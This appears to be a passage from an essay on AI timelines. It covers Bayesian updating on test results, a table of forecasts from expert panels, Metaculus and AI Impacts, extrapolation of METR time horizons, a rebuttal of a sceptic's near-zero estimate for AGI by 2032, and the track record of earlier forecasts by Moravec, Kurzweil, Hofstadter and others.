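Now suppose that machines pass a test of the ability that the function was thought to provide. If the function really is necessary, they had only a 20 percent chance of passing without it. If it isn't, they had an 80 percent chance. The probability that the function is necessary falls to

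(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.06 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.10

The chance of success by the date rises to about 55 percent:

0.10 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.6 ≈ 0.55

The result of a poor test changes a forecast much less. If many of the answers were already on the internet, machines that lacked a necessary function might still pass 70 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for machines that had every necessary function.

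| What happens | Chance that the function is necessary | Chance of success by the date |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 30% | 45% |
| Machines pass the good test | 10% | 55% |
| Machines fail the good test | 63% | 28% |
| Machines pass the poor test | 27% | 46% |
| Machines fail the poor test | 39% | 40% |

People who start with different opinions can learn from the same test and still disagree. Someone who was 90 percent sure that the function is necessary would drop to 69 percent after machines passed the good test, and would raise their estimate of the chance of success from 15 to 25 percent.

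The chance of success here cannot exceed 60 percent, however many tests the machines pass, because the other 40 percent covers everything else that could cause delay, such as a shortage of money, data or electricity. A series of passes may also be weaker evidence than it seems, since ten mathematics tests that all reward the same skill are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

By the same method, the failure to emulate the worm should change the 30 percent very little, because the shortage of data made that failure likely whether or not intelligence depends on an unknown principle.

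### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the latest answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and from "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The figures here from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, are from its list of questions on 26 July 2026. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024).

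| Who | What machines must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | the same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | pass tests of conversation, language and school mathematics, and learn a video game | August 2028 |
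| Metaculus, "general" AI | pass a long conversation test and hard written tests, and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047, if science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts | make every occupation fully automatable | 2116, on the same condition |

The experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such machines exist. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the chance by 2050 is roughly 40 percent (half of 80 percent). This is approximate because the two figures are medians of separate answers.

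The AI Impacts results show how much the wording matters. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the two median dates are 69 years apart. The researchers also answered before language models made most of their recent progress in mathematics and programming, so the survey is a poor guide to what they would answer now. The Forecasting Research Institute raised a similar concern about its own panel in another 2026 report, writing that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

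The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, starts its forecasts from METR's time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) estimate that these horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. According to Alexander, the group guesses that AI will begin to speed up its own development in earnest when it can do tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months.

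This calculation combines those two estimates but is not the group's own forecast. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. Three weeks of work, about 120 hours, is roughly three doublings from there, and three months, about 500 hours, is roughly five. If the trend continues and METR's tasks resemble real research, systems would reach the lower threshold around spring 2027 and the upper one by early 2028. Reaching these thresholds would mark faster AI research, which could come well before machines can do everything people do.

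The median forecasts don't show respondents' reasons, including how many were thinking of gaps in neuroscience. Individual forecasters have explained their reasons more clearly. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) collected answers from ten technologists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected hardware to match the brain fairly soon but thought progress in algorithms was harder to predict. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that existing techniques were not strong enough for language and common sense, and that better ones might be quite different. Ruchir Puri of IBM doubted that machines would soon acquire traits such as empathy and ingenuity.

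Bostrom and Marcus both described a missing method, which engineers might find by experiment, rather than a missing explanation of the brain. LeCun and Byrnes say much the same about language models today.

### The case against human-level machines by 2032

Some sceptics are far more confident than any of these panels. One estimate that circulated in October 2025 was that the chance of AGI within seven years is well below 0.1 percent. AGI here means a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, from no more examples than they need.

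One sceptic argues that automatically graded tests are limited and that a model can do well on them by memorising patterns from its training data. If models were as capable as their scores suggest, they should have transformed office work, yet a METR study found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools. Developers may also run short of new text to train on by about 2028. The sceptic concludes that language models will not lead to AGI, that some unknown approach will have to replace them, and that even if somebody found it tomorrow, turning it into a working system would take more than seven years.

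The argument also draws on failed predictions from the other side. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that machines would read scans better than radiologists within five years, and hospitals still employ many radiologists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That did not happen across the industry, but by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to the company's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026).

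The demand for practical results is the strongest part of this case, and the fact that no car can yet drive itself everywhere supports it. Other parts are out of date. The programmers in METR's study used tools from early 2025. The sceptic also said an unfamiliar video game would defeat a language model, but GPT-6 Astra has since done well on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

Assuming that a new approach would need more than seven years to mature is also risky. In 2018, a handful of papers covered the approach behind today's language models. Seven years later, such models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A successor would start with far more computing power and better software tools. It may not develop as quickly, but this history makes near certainty that it will take longer hard to justify.

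To put the chance that language models reach AGI by 2032 below 0.1 percent, a sceptic must be almost certain that they lack something essential. Suppose the models have a 60 percent chance of reaching AGI by then if they lack nothing essential. The chance that they lack nothing essential must then be below 0.17 percent, since 0.0017 × 0.6 is about 0.001. Even with 10 percent in place of 60, the sceptic must be at least 99 percent sure that something essential is missing. The arguments about tests, data and productivity are good reasons for doubt, but they don't justify anything close to 99 percent certainty.

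### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts that relied on hardware have tended to be too early. The supercomputers Moravec predicted arrived on time or early, but human-level machines did not follow. Yudkowsky dates those supercomputers to 2008, and Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed 10¹³ operations a second in 2002. In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴ operations a second and expected affordable machines of that speed in the 2020s. Yudkowsky made a similar mistake at 19, when he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity.

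Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, one of the fastest consumer graphics cards in 2023, cost about $1,600 and did roughly 8 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second. That is about 1/400 of the speed per $1,000 that Kurzweil had predicted, or perhaps 1/50 with the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. The deadline for his main forecast, that machines will match people in every area by 2029, is still three years away.

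These failures are evidence against the idea that good programs appear as soon as the hardware is fast enough. They are weaker evidence against Cotra's version, because training the systems of 2026 took far more computing power than anyone had in 2010.

Forecasts based on gaps in understanding have often predicted that machines would take longer than they did, at least to master particular skills. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, did so 18 years later. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, a game in which experts seemed to rely on an intuition nobody could explain. A computer did so 19 years later. In both cases, engineers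 found a method that didn't require explaining how people play.

The record is less clear for forecasts about intelligence as a whole, because most of their deadlines haven't passed. In 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Marcus thought it could take 20 to 50 years for machines to read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Machines now do much of this, though not reliably, and the earliest date in his range is 2037. The economist Robin Hanson expected success within about a century if researchers managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they didn't. Brooks predicted that it would take well over 100 years to build machines as intelligent and as conscious as people, and perhaps 50 to 100 years to match a dog. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so it may be impossible to tell whether Brooks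 was right even after a century.
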